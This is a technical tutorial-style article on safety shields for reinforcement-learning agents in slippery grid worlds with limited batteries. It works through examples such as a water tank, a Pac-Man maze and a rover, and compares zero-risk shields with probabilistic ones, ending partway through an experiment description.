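# Shields for agents in stochastic grid worlds with limited batteries

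## The basic concepts of grids, batteries and shields

A shield is a program that monitors an automated agent and blocks or replaces actions that could lead to harm, using a model of the agent's environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) took the idea from research on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to outside inputs, and applied it to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward, so it has to try actions whose effects it does not yet know, and some of these will do damage. Penalties make harmful actions rarer, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that they do not guarantee safety, even after the agent has stopped exploring.

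Researchers often test shields on grids, which are maps of square cells where an agent, such as a robot, a drone or a game character, moves one cell at a time. Shielding an agent on a grid is hard because a move may not end where the agent intended, and because the agent may have a battery that can run out far from any charger.

### A slippery grid as a Markov decision process

The standard model of such a grid is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, one of them the start, and a set of actions. For each state s and action a it gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that the agent lands in state s′. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, use a corridor of five cells by three with slippery cells and a pit. A grid of four by three is enough to put the definitions to work:

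| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | dry | dry | dry |
| start | ice 1 | ice 2 | goal |
| dry | pit | pit | dry |

The agent chooses to move north, east, south or west. On a dry cell, the move always succeeds, unless it is into the outer wall, in which case the agent stays where it is. On an ice cell, the move succeeds with probability 0.9, and the agent slides south into a pit with probability 0.1. A run ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls into a pit.

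A policy is a rule that chooses an action, or a probability distribution over actions, from what has happened so far. The pits are the bad states. A policy is safe if, from the start, its probability of reaching a bad state is at most ν, the safety threshold. Going straight east gets the agent over both ice cells with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so that policy has a risk of 0.19. The detour along the top row takes five moves instead of three and has no risk. Both policies are safe when ν = 0.2, but only the detour is safe when ν = 0.1.

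Two further quantities describe risk from the middle of a run. The minimal risk V_min(s) is the probability of reaching a bad state from s if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The action risk, which Heck and colleagues write as Q_min, is the same probability if the agent takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Each defines the other:

Q_min(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_min(s′), summed over all next states s′

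V_min(s) = 1 if s is bad, and otherwise the smallest Q_min(s, a) over all actions a

These equations can have several solutions. If an agent bumps into a wall forever, for example, its equation only requires its risk to equal itself, which is true of any number. V_min is the smallest solution. A computer can find it by setting every value to 0 except at the bad states and then applying the equations repeatedly. After h rounds, the values are the minimal risks over the next h steps. The action risks for three cells of the grid are as follows.

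| Cell | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| ice 1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.1 |
| ice 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.19 |

The start has V_min = 0 and each ice cell has V_min = 0.1. Going east from the start has an action risk of 0.1, which assumes that the agent will then step off the ice at the first chance. An agent that plans to walk straight across faces a risk of 0.19. A limit on each action's risk therefore differs from a limit ν on the risk of the whole run, and much of the design of probabilistic shields concerns how to get from one to the other.

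An event with a small probability at every step happens almost surely if the agent runs forever. Könighofer and colleagues therefore often consider only the next h steps, and they suggest the mission length or the expected battery life as possible values for h.

### Random outcomes and adversarial outcomes

Authors use "non-deterministic" for two kinds of environment. In one, such as the grid above, the outcome of a move on ice is random, with known probabilities. In the other, the model lists the possible outcomes without probabilities, and an opponent picks among them. *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (Blahoudek, Brázdil et al., 2020) describes these as two interpretations of one kind of model, in which the controller makes some of the choices and the environment makes the rest. It describes an MDP as suitable for a statistically predictable environment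 and a two-player game as suitable for a hostile one.

An MDP becomes a game when we remove its probabilities and let an opponent choose among the possible outcomes. On the slippery grid, an opponent who can choose the slide always will, so both ice cells become as bad as the pits and only the detour remains safe. Könighofer and colleagues call the game a "deterministic" model because the next state is fixed once both players have moved. That term can mislead, so "random" and "adversarial" are clearer names for the two models.

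The two readings agree when the threshold ν is 0. A run that reaches a bad state does so after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible outcomes has a positive probability. A policy therefore never reaches a bad state against the opponent if and only if it reaches one with probability zero in the MDP. When ν is above zero, whether a policy meets the threshold depends on the probabilities of the outcomes.

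### Blocking before the choice or after it

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is not allowed. Alshiekh and colleagues, who set out both designs for reinforcement learning, call them preemptive and post-posed shielding. If the rule is to block every action with a risk above 0.15, a pre-shield on the first ice cell offers north and west. If the agent chooses east there, a post-shield executes north or west instead.

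Either design can be converted into the other. The pre-shield's list consists of all the actions that the post-shield would not replace. Converting a pre-shield into a post-shield requires a rule for choosing replacements, and Heck and colleagues use the actions whose risk equals V_min, which are the safest available.

Pre-shields and post-shields differ more in practice than they do formally. Several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a pre-shield easy to install. A post-shield doesn't need this support, and it works even on an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy. Its weakness is that during learning, when it replaces an action, the agent receives the reward for the replacement rather than for the action it proposed. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the reward to the action that was executed. Alshiekh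 and colleagues consider either punishing the rejected action or giving it the same reward as its replacement. They conclude that under either treatment the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

A shield, wherever it is placed, must be both safe and permissive. It is safe if the shielded behaviour satisfies the specification whatever the agent proposes, and it is more permissive the more of the agent's own behaviour it leaves unchanged. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a shield can be fully permissive by allowing every action, or safe but useless by allowing only moves into the grid's western wall.

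*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates the effect of this balance with a simulated drone that has to deliver a package among buildings, where the wind in each cell pushes it off course with probability 0.05. Under a shield that allows no risk over the next 20 steps, the drone learned to fly round a building, and its final reward was lower. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05 on the risk of each action, it learned a route between the buildings, a little further from the walls than the route of an unshielded drone. Under both of these shields, the drone also learned faster and earned more reward than without a shield. These results come from one small grid, and the article warns that a restrictive shield can also slow learning. A shield with ν = 0 can meet both demands in full, but Heck and colleagues prove that for thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can do so in every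 MDP.

### Two ways to represent a battery

The direct way to add a battery to an MDP is to make the charge part of the state. Each state is then a pair, the cell and the number of units left, and states where the battery is empty away from the goal also count as bad. The definitions stay the same. Suppose that every move on the slippery grid, including a bump, uses one unit and that there is no charger. If the agent starts with five units, it has enough charge for the detour, so V_min is 0. With four units, it can only reach the goal by the straight line over the ice, and V_min rises to 0.19. The same cell has two different minimal risks, so a shield that ignores the battery would be wrong here. Including the charge makes the number of states grow in proportion to the battery's capacity.

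Alternatively the level stays outside the state, as a number that a simple rule updates. Blahoudek and colleagues call a model of this kind a consumption MDP. It assigns each action in each state a cost in whole units, marks some states as reload states, and fixes a capacity, the most that the battery can hold. The update after an action of cost c goes like this:

- if the agent acts from an ordinary state, the new level is the old level minus c;
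- if it acts from a reload state, the new level is the capacity minus c;
- if c is more than the battery holds at that moment, the run has failed, and no later reload repairs it.

Recharging is a single event that always fills the battery. This suits a vehicle that plugs in and waits, but poorly describes one that a solar panel charges gradually as it drives. The battery level may drop to zero but not below, so an agent may use its last unit of charge to reach a charging station.

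### A rover three cells from its goal

For example, suppose a rover is in a straight corridor, three cells from its goal, with no charger on the way. Each attempt to move uses one unit of battery. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise, the wheels spin and the rover stays put. Trying to move forward is the only useful action, so the rover's minimal risk is the probability that its battery runs out before it has made three successful moves.

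With five units this happens if at most two of five attempts succeed. The probabilities of zero, one and two successes are 0.00032, 0.0064 and 0.0512, which add up to 0.058. The same sum for other batteries gives:

| Units at the start | Probability of running out before the goal |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.181 |
| 5 | 0.058 |
| 6 | 0.017 |
| 7 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 0.001 |

The recursion for V_min gives the same figures. After one attempt, the rover has four units left and is either two cells away (risk 0.0272) or still three cells away (risk 0.1808), so the risk before the attempt is 0.8 × 0.0272 + 0.2 × 0.1808, which is again 0.058.

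Every extra unit cuts the risk by a factor of about three or four in the lower half of the table, but no finite battery brings it to zero. With n units, the wheels can spin n times in a row with probability 0.2 to the power n, which is positive for every n. If an opponent rather than chance decided when the wheels spin, the rover would stay where it is until the battery was flat. A specification that the rover must never run out therefore forbids the trip with any finite battery, and a shield enforcing it would have to keep the rover on its charger. A specification with ν = 0.05 allows the trip with six or more units, and one with ν = 0.01 allows it with seven or more.

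It makes sense to require that the battery never run out when the agent has a strategy that keeps a charger within reach whatever happens, for instance because a failed move sends it down a longer road of known length. If moves can fail any number of times between two chargers, only a requirement that the battery run out "with probability at most ν" allows the agent any actions.

### When the agent cannot see its state

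So far the rover has known where it is. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only observations, such as a noisy position reading, instead of the state itself. Suppose the rover cannot tell whether its wheels gripped. After two attempts it has advanced by zero, one or two cells with probabilities 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64. This distribution is its belief, and the set of cells with positive probability, here all three, is the belief support. To update the support, one takes every state that the last action could have led to from any state in the old support, then removes those that do not fit the new observation. The support holds less information than the belief, but a finite model has only finitely many supports. They are enough for a specification that something must never happen, because an action is acceptable only if the agent can stay safe afterwards whichever state in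 the support is the true one. Computing policies for POMDPs is hard and in general undecidable, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a cautious approach, a shield that allows only some of the safe actions.

### The assumption that the model is known and correct

Every guarantee that a shield gives applies to a model. It carries over to the world only if the designer knows the safety-relevant part of the model and has it right. For a drone, that part includes the wind and the walls but not the air temperature or the delivery address. If the model lacks a pit, no shield computed from it will keep the agent out of that pit. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into their mathematics by requiring nothing further of the shield once the environment does something that the model rules out.

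How accurate the model must be depends on the specification. For "never", the model must list all possible outcomes, but their probabilities do not matter. For a positive ν, the guarantee also depends heavily on the probabilities. Suppose the designer of the rover's shield believes that the wheels spin with probability 0.2, sets ν = 0.05 and sends the rover off with six units. If the true probability is 0.3, the risk is 0.070 instead of the calculated 0.017. This exceeds ν, so the guarantee is false even though the shield was computed correctly.

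Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the need for a fully specified model a strong assumption. They assume only that the designer knows which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. The program estimates the probabilities while the agent learns, and recomputes the shield as the estimates improve. Some of their estimators produce an interval for each probability. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. A shield that is too cautious can keep the agent from gathering the data that would show a blocked action to be acceptable.

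*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) also uses intervals, and lets an adversary choose the worst probabilities inside them. A rover whose wheels spin with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 must then plan for 0.3, and needs seven units instead of six for ν = 0.05. The experiments compared these robust shields with shields built on single best estimates, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. With few or moderate numbers of samples, the shields built on best estimates frequently missed the required safety level. The robust shields met it but led to lower rewards, and with very few samples the intervals were sometimes too wide to build a shield. The safety figures come from 15 evaluation episodes per configuration, averaged over three training runs, so they are too coarse to measure small risks. The guarantee for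 the robust shields follows from a proof rather than from these figures, but it holds only with the confidence of the intervals, which was 95% in these experiments.

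## Shields that allow no risk, in a grid with bombs and a water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues build shields for specifications that allow no risk, so they can treat chance as an opponent. They turn the specification and the model into a game, find the positions from which the agent can always avoid a violation, and block every action that might lead outside them.

### Building the game

The specification is an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the agent's actions and their outcomes. In one of the test grids, the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The robot's position alone does not show whether it is about to break this rule, so the automaton has to count the consecutive steps spent on a bomb. Designers can also write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation that describes sequences of events with operators such as "always" and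 "next". Existing algorithms translate safety rules in this notation into automata.

The model of the environment is a second automaton, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. It covers only what matters for safety. It must include every sequence of events that can occur, and may include some that cannot. A finite model can therefore describe an environment that has infinitely many states, or one that the designer knows only roughly.

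Each state of the game pairs a state of the specification with a state of the abstraction. The agent picks an action, and the opponent picks one of the outcomes the abstraction allows. The agent loses if the specification automaton enters its error state. If something happens that the abstraction rules out, the game moves to a "paradise" state, where the agent has permanently won.

A simple procedure solves the game:

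1. Mark the error states as lost.
2. Mark a state as lost if, whatever the agent does there, the opponent can move to a lost state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing new.

The states that remain form the winning region. The procedure always stops because there are finitely many states. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it takes time proportional to the size of the game graph. The shield allows an action if and only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region. It may therefore block an action long before any damage would occur, just as a car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge.

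### The water tank, worked by hand

Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot water tank with a capacity of 100 litres as their running example. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the inlet valve is open, and none when it is closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

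To do the calculation by hand, we can round the level to whole litres and allow levels from 1 to 99. Each second, the level stays the same or falls by 1 if the valve is closed, and stays the same or rises by 1 or 2 if the valve is open. The state must also record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one, two, or at least three seconds, which makes six valve states. The agent may switch the valve only after it has been open or closed for at least three seconds.

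| Round | States lost near the bottom | States lost near the top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 litre, valve closed for 1 or 2 seconds | 98 or 99 litres, valve open for 1 or 2 seconds |
| 2 | 2 litres, valve closed for 1 second | 96 or 97 litres, valve open for 1 second |
| 3 | none | none |

In round 1, the state with 1 litre and a valve that has been closed for one second is lost because the valve has to stay closed and the last litre may flow out. In round 2, the state with 2 litres and a valve closed for one second is lost because the level may drop to 1 litre while the valve is still locked, a state already lost in round 1. With 2 litres and a valve closed for two seconds, the agent is safe because it can open the valve by the time the level reaches 1 litre. Round 3 adds no states, so the procedure ends with nine lost states.

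We can now read off the shield. While the valve is locked, the agent has no choice to make. Otherwise, the shield blocks the following actions:

| Valve setting for at least 3 seconds | Level | Blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| closed | 1 | keeping it closed |
| closed | 94 or more | opening it |
| open | 1 to 3 | closing it |
| open | 98 or more | keeping it open |

These limits match those in the paper, where the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 and forbids opening it above 93. The upper limit follows from the worst case, in which three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow raise the level from 93 to 99. The paper's version of the game has six valve states for each of a hundred levels, plus one error state and one paradise state. Most of these 602 states are winning.

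The tank acts as a battery, with its level as part of the state and the valve as the charger. Requiring no risk works here because the tank's losses are bounded, unlike those of the rover in the corridor. The tank loses at most 3 litres while the valve is locked shut, and its level never falls while the valve is open.

Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield for the tank in less than a second. They then trained two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, with and without the shield. All four agents found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found one much sooner.

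### Why the shield is both safe and fully permissive

If the game is in the winning region, at least one action keeps it there whatever the opponent does, and the shield allows only such actions. The game therefore stays in the winning region and never reaches an error state, because the region contains none.

The shield is permissive if it never interferes with a safe policy. If the shield blocks an action, the opponent can choose an outcome of that action that leads to a lost state, and from there it can force a violation. Because the random and adversarial readings agree at ν = 0, any policy that takes the blocked action in a situation it can reach has a positive risk and is not safe. A safe policy therefore never takes a blocked action, so the shield does not interfere with it. Heck and colleagues restate this result in their framework for MDPs, alongside their impossibility proof for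 thresholds between 0 and 1.

Because the threshold is zero, there is no risk to divide among cells. Whether an action is acceptable in one cell therefore doesn't depend on what the agent did before or would do in other cells, so a fixed list of allowed actions for each state of the game is enough.

The shield is fully permissive only relative to its model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for each blocked action, there is an MDP consistent with the abstraction and all observations so far in which the action carries a risk that no later behaviour can remove. The real environment may be a different MDP. For example, if the tank's true outflow never exceeded half a litre per second, closing the valve at 3 litres would be harmless, but the shield would still forbid it.

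### Bombs and a moving opponent

Alshiekh and colleagues tested the method on two grids in which a robot must visit coloured regions in a given order. The robot learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. It received a reward for completing the tour and a penalty for violating a safety rule.

The smaller grid has 9 by 9 cells, with walls and four bombs. Computing its shield took 2 seconds. The experiment compared an unshielded robot, an unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions, and a robot with a post-shield. The shielded robot submitted a ranking of three actions at each step, and the shield executed the highest-ranked safe one. If all three were unsafe, the shield chose another action. Only the unshielded robots had episodes with negative reward. The larger penalties did not speed up learning, and the robot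 trained with them never reached the maximum reward of the other two.

In the larger, 15-by-9 grid, another agent circles the centre and the robot must not collide with it. The shield for this grid took 0.6 seconds to compute. The experiment compared robots that ranked one action with robots that ranked three, each with and without a penalty for rejected actions. Only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the optimal path. Rankings help partly because the robot can learn about several actions from one step. When the shield rejects an action, the robot updates its estimates for at least two actions if it ranked one, and for up to four if it ranked three.

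These learning curves cover about 100 episodes, and the authors do not state how many runs each curve is based on. They also describe no slippery cells, so the grids test whether a shield can handle walls, rules with memory and another agent, but not random moves. The 2018 conference version by Alshiekh and colleagues leaves out the bombs and adds an 18-by-5-cell maze modelled on Pac-Man. The shielded agent cleared this maze from the first episode, and computing the shield took less than 7 seconds.

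Another test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield enforced this rule and also forbade surfacing when the submarine had enough oxygen and no rescued divers on board. The shielded agent never broke either rule and scored about the same as without a shield.

### Random outcomes can leave almost nothing to allow

A shield for ν = 0 blocks any risky action, however small the risk. Suppose that each second the valve is closed, the tank loses a litre with probability 0.1. Closing the valve for three seconds then empties a tank of 3 litres with probability 0.001 and a tank of 1 litre with probability 0.271. The shield blocks this action in both cases.

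On a grid, the effect can be much larger. If every move may slip in any direction and the agent cannot stand still, the opponent can steer it from any cell into a pit, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists. If the agent can stand still safely, every cell outside the pits is winning, but once the agent arrives next to a pit, the shield must block every move from then on, because any move might end in the pit.

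*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows danger spreading this way on its drone map. In the part it works through, the drone flies north or east, and the wind may push it diagonally. A cell beside a building is dangerous because the wind can turn either move into a crash. The next rounds add cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps, until the shield closes off a wide margin around the building.

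The worst-case view fits better when the uncertainty comes from another agent's unpredictable behaviour. In a second demonstration, the article treats another drone as trying to collide with the learning one. Over five runs, the shielded drone never violated safety and learned to deliver its package in a fraction of the time. The unshielded drone eventually reached a similar reward, but only after many violations. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a tool for shielding grid worlds, makes the same distinction in its examples, using a threshold of 0 for a grid with an adversary and thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 for one where the agent may slip into lava.

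### What to do instead of a blocked action

When a post-shield rejects an action, it must execute another one instead. The safety guarantee holds for any replacement from the allowed list, but the choice affects how well the agent does its task and what it learns. Alshiekh and colleagues let the shield use any safe action, as long as the rule for choosing it stays the same over time. The shield and the environment then behave together like a single MDP, so a learning algorithm that converges on MDPs still converges if it can observe the shield's state.

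*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two common kinds of replacement, a random choice among the safe actions and a fixed fallback controller, such as one that always brakes. The fallback controller may be the only option when there is no time to work out the full set of safe actions. The paper also compares replacement with masking, which is the pre-shield's approach, and with projection, which executes the safe action closest to the rejected one. Replacement did best on average over five learning algorithms, and adding a penalty for rejected actions improved results further.

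Their test problems were balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, so the ranking may not carry over to grids. Projection in particular needs a measure of distance between actions, and on a grid it is unclear whether north or south is closer to east. The finding on penalties is also the opposite of the result in the 15 by 9 grid, which suggests that whether to penalise a rejected action depends on the task.

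Neither random actions nor fixed fallbacks take the goal into account. A robot that stops in front of every obstacle is safe but may never reach its goal. Alshiekh and colleagues address this by ranking actions according to the agent's own preferences, but those may be out of date if the environment has changed since training.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) chooses the replacement action by looking ahead. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also builds a model of the environment and learns from moves simulated in it. The shield checks whether the agent's preferred route is safe for the next N steps. If it isn't, the program copies the reward estimates for the nearby states and simulates moves there, replacing every unsafe move with a safe one. It updates the copied estimates from these simulations and uses them to pick an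 action, with some random exploration. An ordinary shield checks this action before the agent executes it, so the safety guarantee holds even if the prediction is poor. The guarantee requires a safe fallback controller, which the method assumes the designer already has.

The experiments used 6-by-6 and 7-by-7 grids that changed after training. In one, new obstacles blocked the learned path, and in the other, a gate on the path stayed closed until the third step. The table gives the number of steps to the goal divided by the smallest possible number, averaged over six starting cells.

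| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q without a shield | collides | collides |
| Dyna-Q retrained in the changed grid | 1.000 | 1.354 |
| Shield that replaces unsafe moves with "stop" | never arrives | 1.000 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | never arrives | 1.073 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 |

Looking one step further ahead was enough to get past the new obstacles. The "stop" shield did best at the gate only because waiting happened to be right. Had the gate stayed closed until step 7 or later, walking round would have been better. Prediction also takes time. In the grid with new obstacles, each step took 1.15 seconds with N = 1 and 1.76 seconds with N = 2, against 0.72 seconds for the retrained agent.

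Jin and colleagues claim that their estimates converge to the optimal ones only if the obstacles stand still, the model is complete and N is large enough to cover every state the agent can reach. Moving obstacles are much harder to plan around, because an obstacle that moves one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of the larger grid. The agent's own moves always succeed in these grids. If they could slip in any direction, the shield would have to consider just as many cells for the agent.

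## Shields that limit the risk of each action, from Pac-Man to slippery grids

A shield that allows no risk can leave a robot stuck on slippery ground. An alternative is to calculate the risk of each available action and block only the actions whose risk is too high. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues built such a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2020, first released in 2018) and tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man and on forklifts in a warehouse.

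### Leaving the dots out of Pac-Man

In Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eats dots and tries not to be caught by ghosts. A full MDP of the game has to record which dots are left, because the rewards depend on them. Every dot doubles the number of states, and the classic maze has about 10^50 states. But the dots don't affect whether a ghost can catch the player from a given position. Jansen and colleagues therefore compute the shield on a smaller, "safety-relevant" MDP. Its states contain only the player's position, the ghosts' positions and whose turn it is, which leaves about 10^12 states. The learning algorithm still plays the full game.

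The player's own moves always succeed in this model, so all the randomness comes from the ghosts. To estimate their behaviour, a program records how often each ghost turns in each direction in small mazes, with separate counts for the player's rough position (near or far, north or south, east or west). If a ghost turned east in 30 of 40 cases when the player was near and to the east, the model gives that turn a probability of 0.75. The program then reuses these probabilities in larger mazes, assuming that the ghosts behave the same way there.

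### Comparing each action with the safest one

The next step is model checking, which calculates the probability that a model violates a specification. Here it gives the action risk of every move over the next ten steps. Jansen and colleagues chose a finite horizon partly because errors in the model of the ghosts add up over time.

The shield then allows action a in state s if

δ · Q_min(s, a) ≤ V_min(s)

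where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. With δ = 0.5, it allows any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest one. A higher δ therefore makes the shield stricter.

Under this rule, the safest action is always allowed, so the agent always has a move. Because the safest actions stay available in every state, blocking the others does not change V_min, and a program can compute the shield for each state separately. The program stores the risks in a table, so δ can change during a run without recalculating them. Jansen and colleagues change δ to loosen the shield when the agent stops making progress and tighten it again once progress resumes.

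The rule can be too strict or too lax, depending on V_min. If V_min is 0, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0, so for any δ above 0 the shield blocks every action with a positive risk, however small. If V_min is at least δ, the shield allows even an action that leads to certain disaster. For example, with δ = 0.5, it allows every action when the safest one has a risk of 0.5.

The problem at zero can affect the whole run. If the agent starts in a state with V_min = 0 and the horizon is unlimited, the shield allows only actions without risk. These lead only to other states with V_min = 0, where the same restriction applies. The shield therefore behaves like the one for ν = 0 from the previous section, whatever the value of δ. Heck and colleagues observed this in all their test models. In Pac-Man, the ten-step horizon prevents this, because a move with no risk over the next ten steps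 can still lead to a position from which a ghost may catch the player on the eleventh.

Heck and colleagues also test an additive version, which allows an action if its risk exceeds V_min by at most δ. A third option is to set the same absolute limit in every state. The table shows all three rules applied to the slippery grid from the first section and to an agent in a corner whose two actions have risks of 0.5 and 0.9.

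| Proposed action | Its risk | V_min | Multiplicative, δ = 0.5 | Additive, δ = 0.1 | Absolute limit of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| east from the start | 0.1 | 0 | blocks | allows | allows |
| east from ice 1 | 0.19 | 0.1 | allows | allows | blocks |
| riskier action in the corner | 0.9 | 0.5 | allows | blocks | blocks |

The multiplicative shield stops the agent from stepping onto the ice, but would let it continue across if it were already there. In the corner, both actions are riskier than the absolute limit allows, so the absolute shield needs an extra rule to permit any action.

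### Splitting up the calculation

Even 10^12 states are too many to check at once. Jansen and colleagues therefore look at one decision at a time and include only the positions that the player and the ghosts can reach within ten steps. They also ignore ghosts too far away to matter. This replaces one calculation with many smaller ones, each on an MDP of about a million states.

They also calculate the risk from each ghost separately and then combine the risks. If one ghost catches the player with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.2, and the two events are independent, the combined risk is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28.

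This shortcut can underestimate the risk, because the safest response to one ghost may be the worst to another. Suppose ghosts approach the player from both ends of a long corridor. The player can escape the western ghost by running east and the eastern ghost by running west, so each ghost alone may pose no risk over the next ten steps. Combining the two risks of 0 gives a total risk of 0, even though the player is trapped.

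### Results in Pac-Man and the warehouse

In the Pac-Man experiments, the agent earned 10 points for each dot, lost 1 point per step, gained 500 for clearing the maze and lost 500 when caught. It learned through a form of Q-learning with three features: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. The table shows averages over the 300 training episodes.

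| Maze and ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without and with shield | Share of games won without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 584 s | −360 and 535 | 0.04 and 0.84 |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 1,072 s | −196 and 254 | 0.04 and 0.40 |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 3,681 s | −221 and −41 | 0.01 and 0.07 |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 19,941 s | −129 and 340 | 0.00 and 0.00 |

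The shield raised the score in every maze, but its effect on the share of games won shrank with more ghosts. In the largest maze, the shielded agent won no games. It averaged 340 points per game, so it must have eaten at least 84 dots on average before a ghost caught it. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. Treating the ghosts separately may also have contributed to the losses, for the reason given above.

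In the warehouse, the agent controls one forklift that must collect packages and bring them to the exit without colliding with other forklifts in the narrow corridors. The experiment varied how much of the map the shield covered. Without a shield, the agent succeeded in 16% of episodes and scored −186 on average. These figures rose to 31% and −28 when the shield covered the two crossings nearest the exit, and to 71% and 420 when it covered eight. Covering more crossings made little difference. A designer can therefore avoid much of the computation by shielding only the places where collisions are likely.

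These experiments measure how much a shield helps a simple agent early in its training. They do not test whether total risk stays below a chosen threshold. The only randomness comes from other agents, and slippery cells came with later tools.

### From a grid to a shield in three steps

Pranger and Könighofer's *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents a current set of tools for this kind of shield. Tempest calculates the risks. It extends Storm, the model checker that Jansen and colleagues used. The new library tempestpy makes Tempest available in Python, the language most reinforcement learning researchers use. MiniGridSafe is a collection of test grids based on MiniGrid, a popular library of grid worlds.

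MiniGridSafe adds two kinds of random movement to MiniGrid. On a slippery tile, the agent may slide to the left or right of its intended direction, or in the direction the tile tilts. With "sticky actions", the environment may repeat the agent's action several times. The library also adds other actors, which follow a list of tasks such as going to a certain cell, moving at random for some steps or following the agent.

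To train a shielded agent in one of these grids, a user goes through three steps:

1. One command translates the grid into a model in PRISM, a language for describing MDPs and games. The user doesn't have to write any of the model.
2. Tempest computes the risk of every action in every state for a given safety property, for example the smallest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. It does this once, before training.
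3. The user sets a limit on the action risk, such as 0.05, and wraps the environment in a pre-shield or a post-shield. For a post-shield, the user also chooses how to replace blocked actions.

The automatic translation spares users the hardest part of the work. For an environment outside MiniGridSafe, they have to write the PRISM model by hand, along with a function that converts each observation into a state of that model. Tempest still lists every state individually when it computes a shield, so it can only handle small models. Pranger and Könighofer plan to remove this restriction.

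The pre-shield uses an absolute limit on risk, so the agent can reach a state where no action is within the limit. Pranger and Könighofer call such a state dangerous, and there the shield allows the actions with the lowest risk. On the slippery grid with a limit of 0.05, for instance, every action on the first ice cell is too risky, so the shield allows north and west, each with a risk of 0.1.

An agent can end up in a dangerous state without ever taking a forbidden action. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.05 to a state where V_min is 0.8, and otherwise to a state without risk. The action's risk is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so a limit of 0.05 allows it. But one time in twenty, the agent will then face a risk of at least 0.8, and the limit will no longer restrict anything.

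### Opponents and chance in the same model

When a grid contains other actors, MiniGridSafe translates it into a stochastic game, where each state belongs to the agent or an opponent, and whoever owns the current state chooses the action. Chance then determines the outcome, as in an MDP. The action risk is the probability that an action leads to a bad state if the agent afterwards acts as safely as possible and the opponents do as much harm as they can.

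A stochastic game is less pessimistic than the games in the previous section, where the opponent also chose the random outcomes. Suppose a guard stands next to the robot, and any attempt to grab it succeeds with probability 0.3. If the guard tries half the time, the risk of staying there for one step is 0.15 in an MDP. In a stochastic game, the guard is assumed to try, so the risk is 0.3. If we remove all the probabilities, the opponent can also make the attempt succeed, and the risk becomes 1. A shield with a limit of 0.2 would therefore let the robot stay under the first model but not under the other two.

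Tempest previously had no sound method for such games, that is, no method guaranteed to give accurate results. Repeatedly applying the equations for V_min, starting from zero, gives values that approach the true risk from below. If a program stops too early, its risk estimates are too low and the shield allows actions it should block. The new version of Tempest includes a sound method for stochastic games, and tempestpy uses sound methods by default.

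### A slippery cliff and a patrol

Pranger and Könighofer demonstrated the tools on two grids, with five training runs for each setting. The agents learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for training neural networks. Agents with a shield used a version of PPO that accepts lists of allowed actions.

In the first grid, the agent has to reach a goal past a field of lava. On the slippery tiles, it slides north or south with probability 0.1, depending on the tilt. It receives 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for slipping into the lava.

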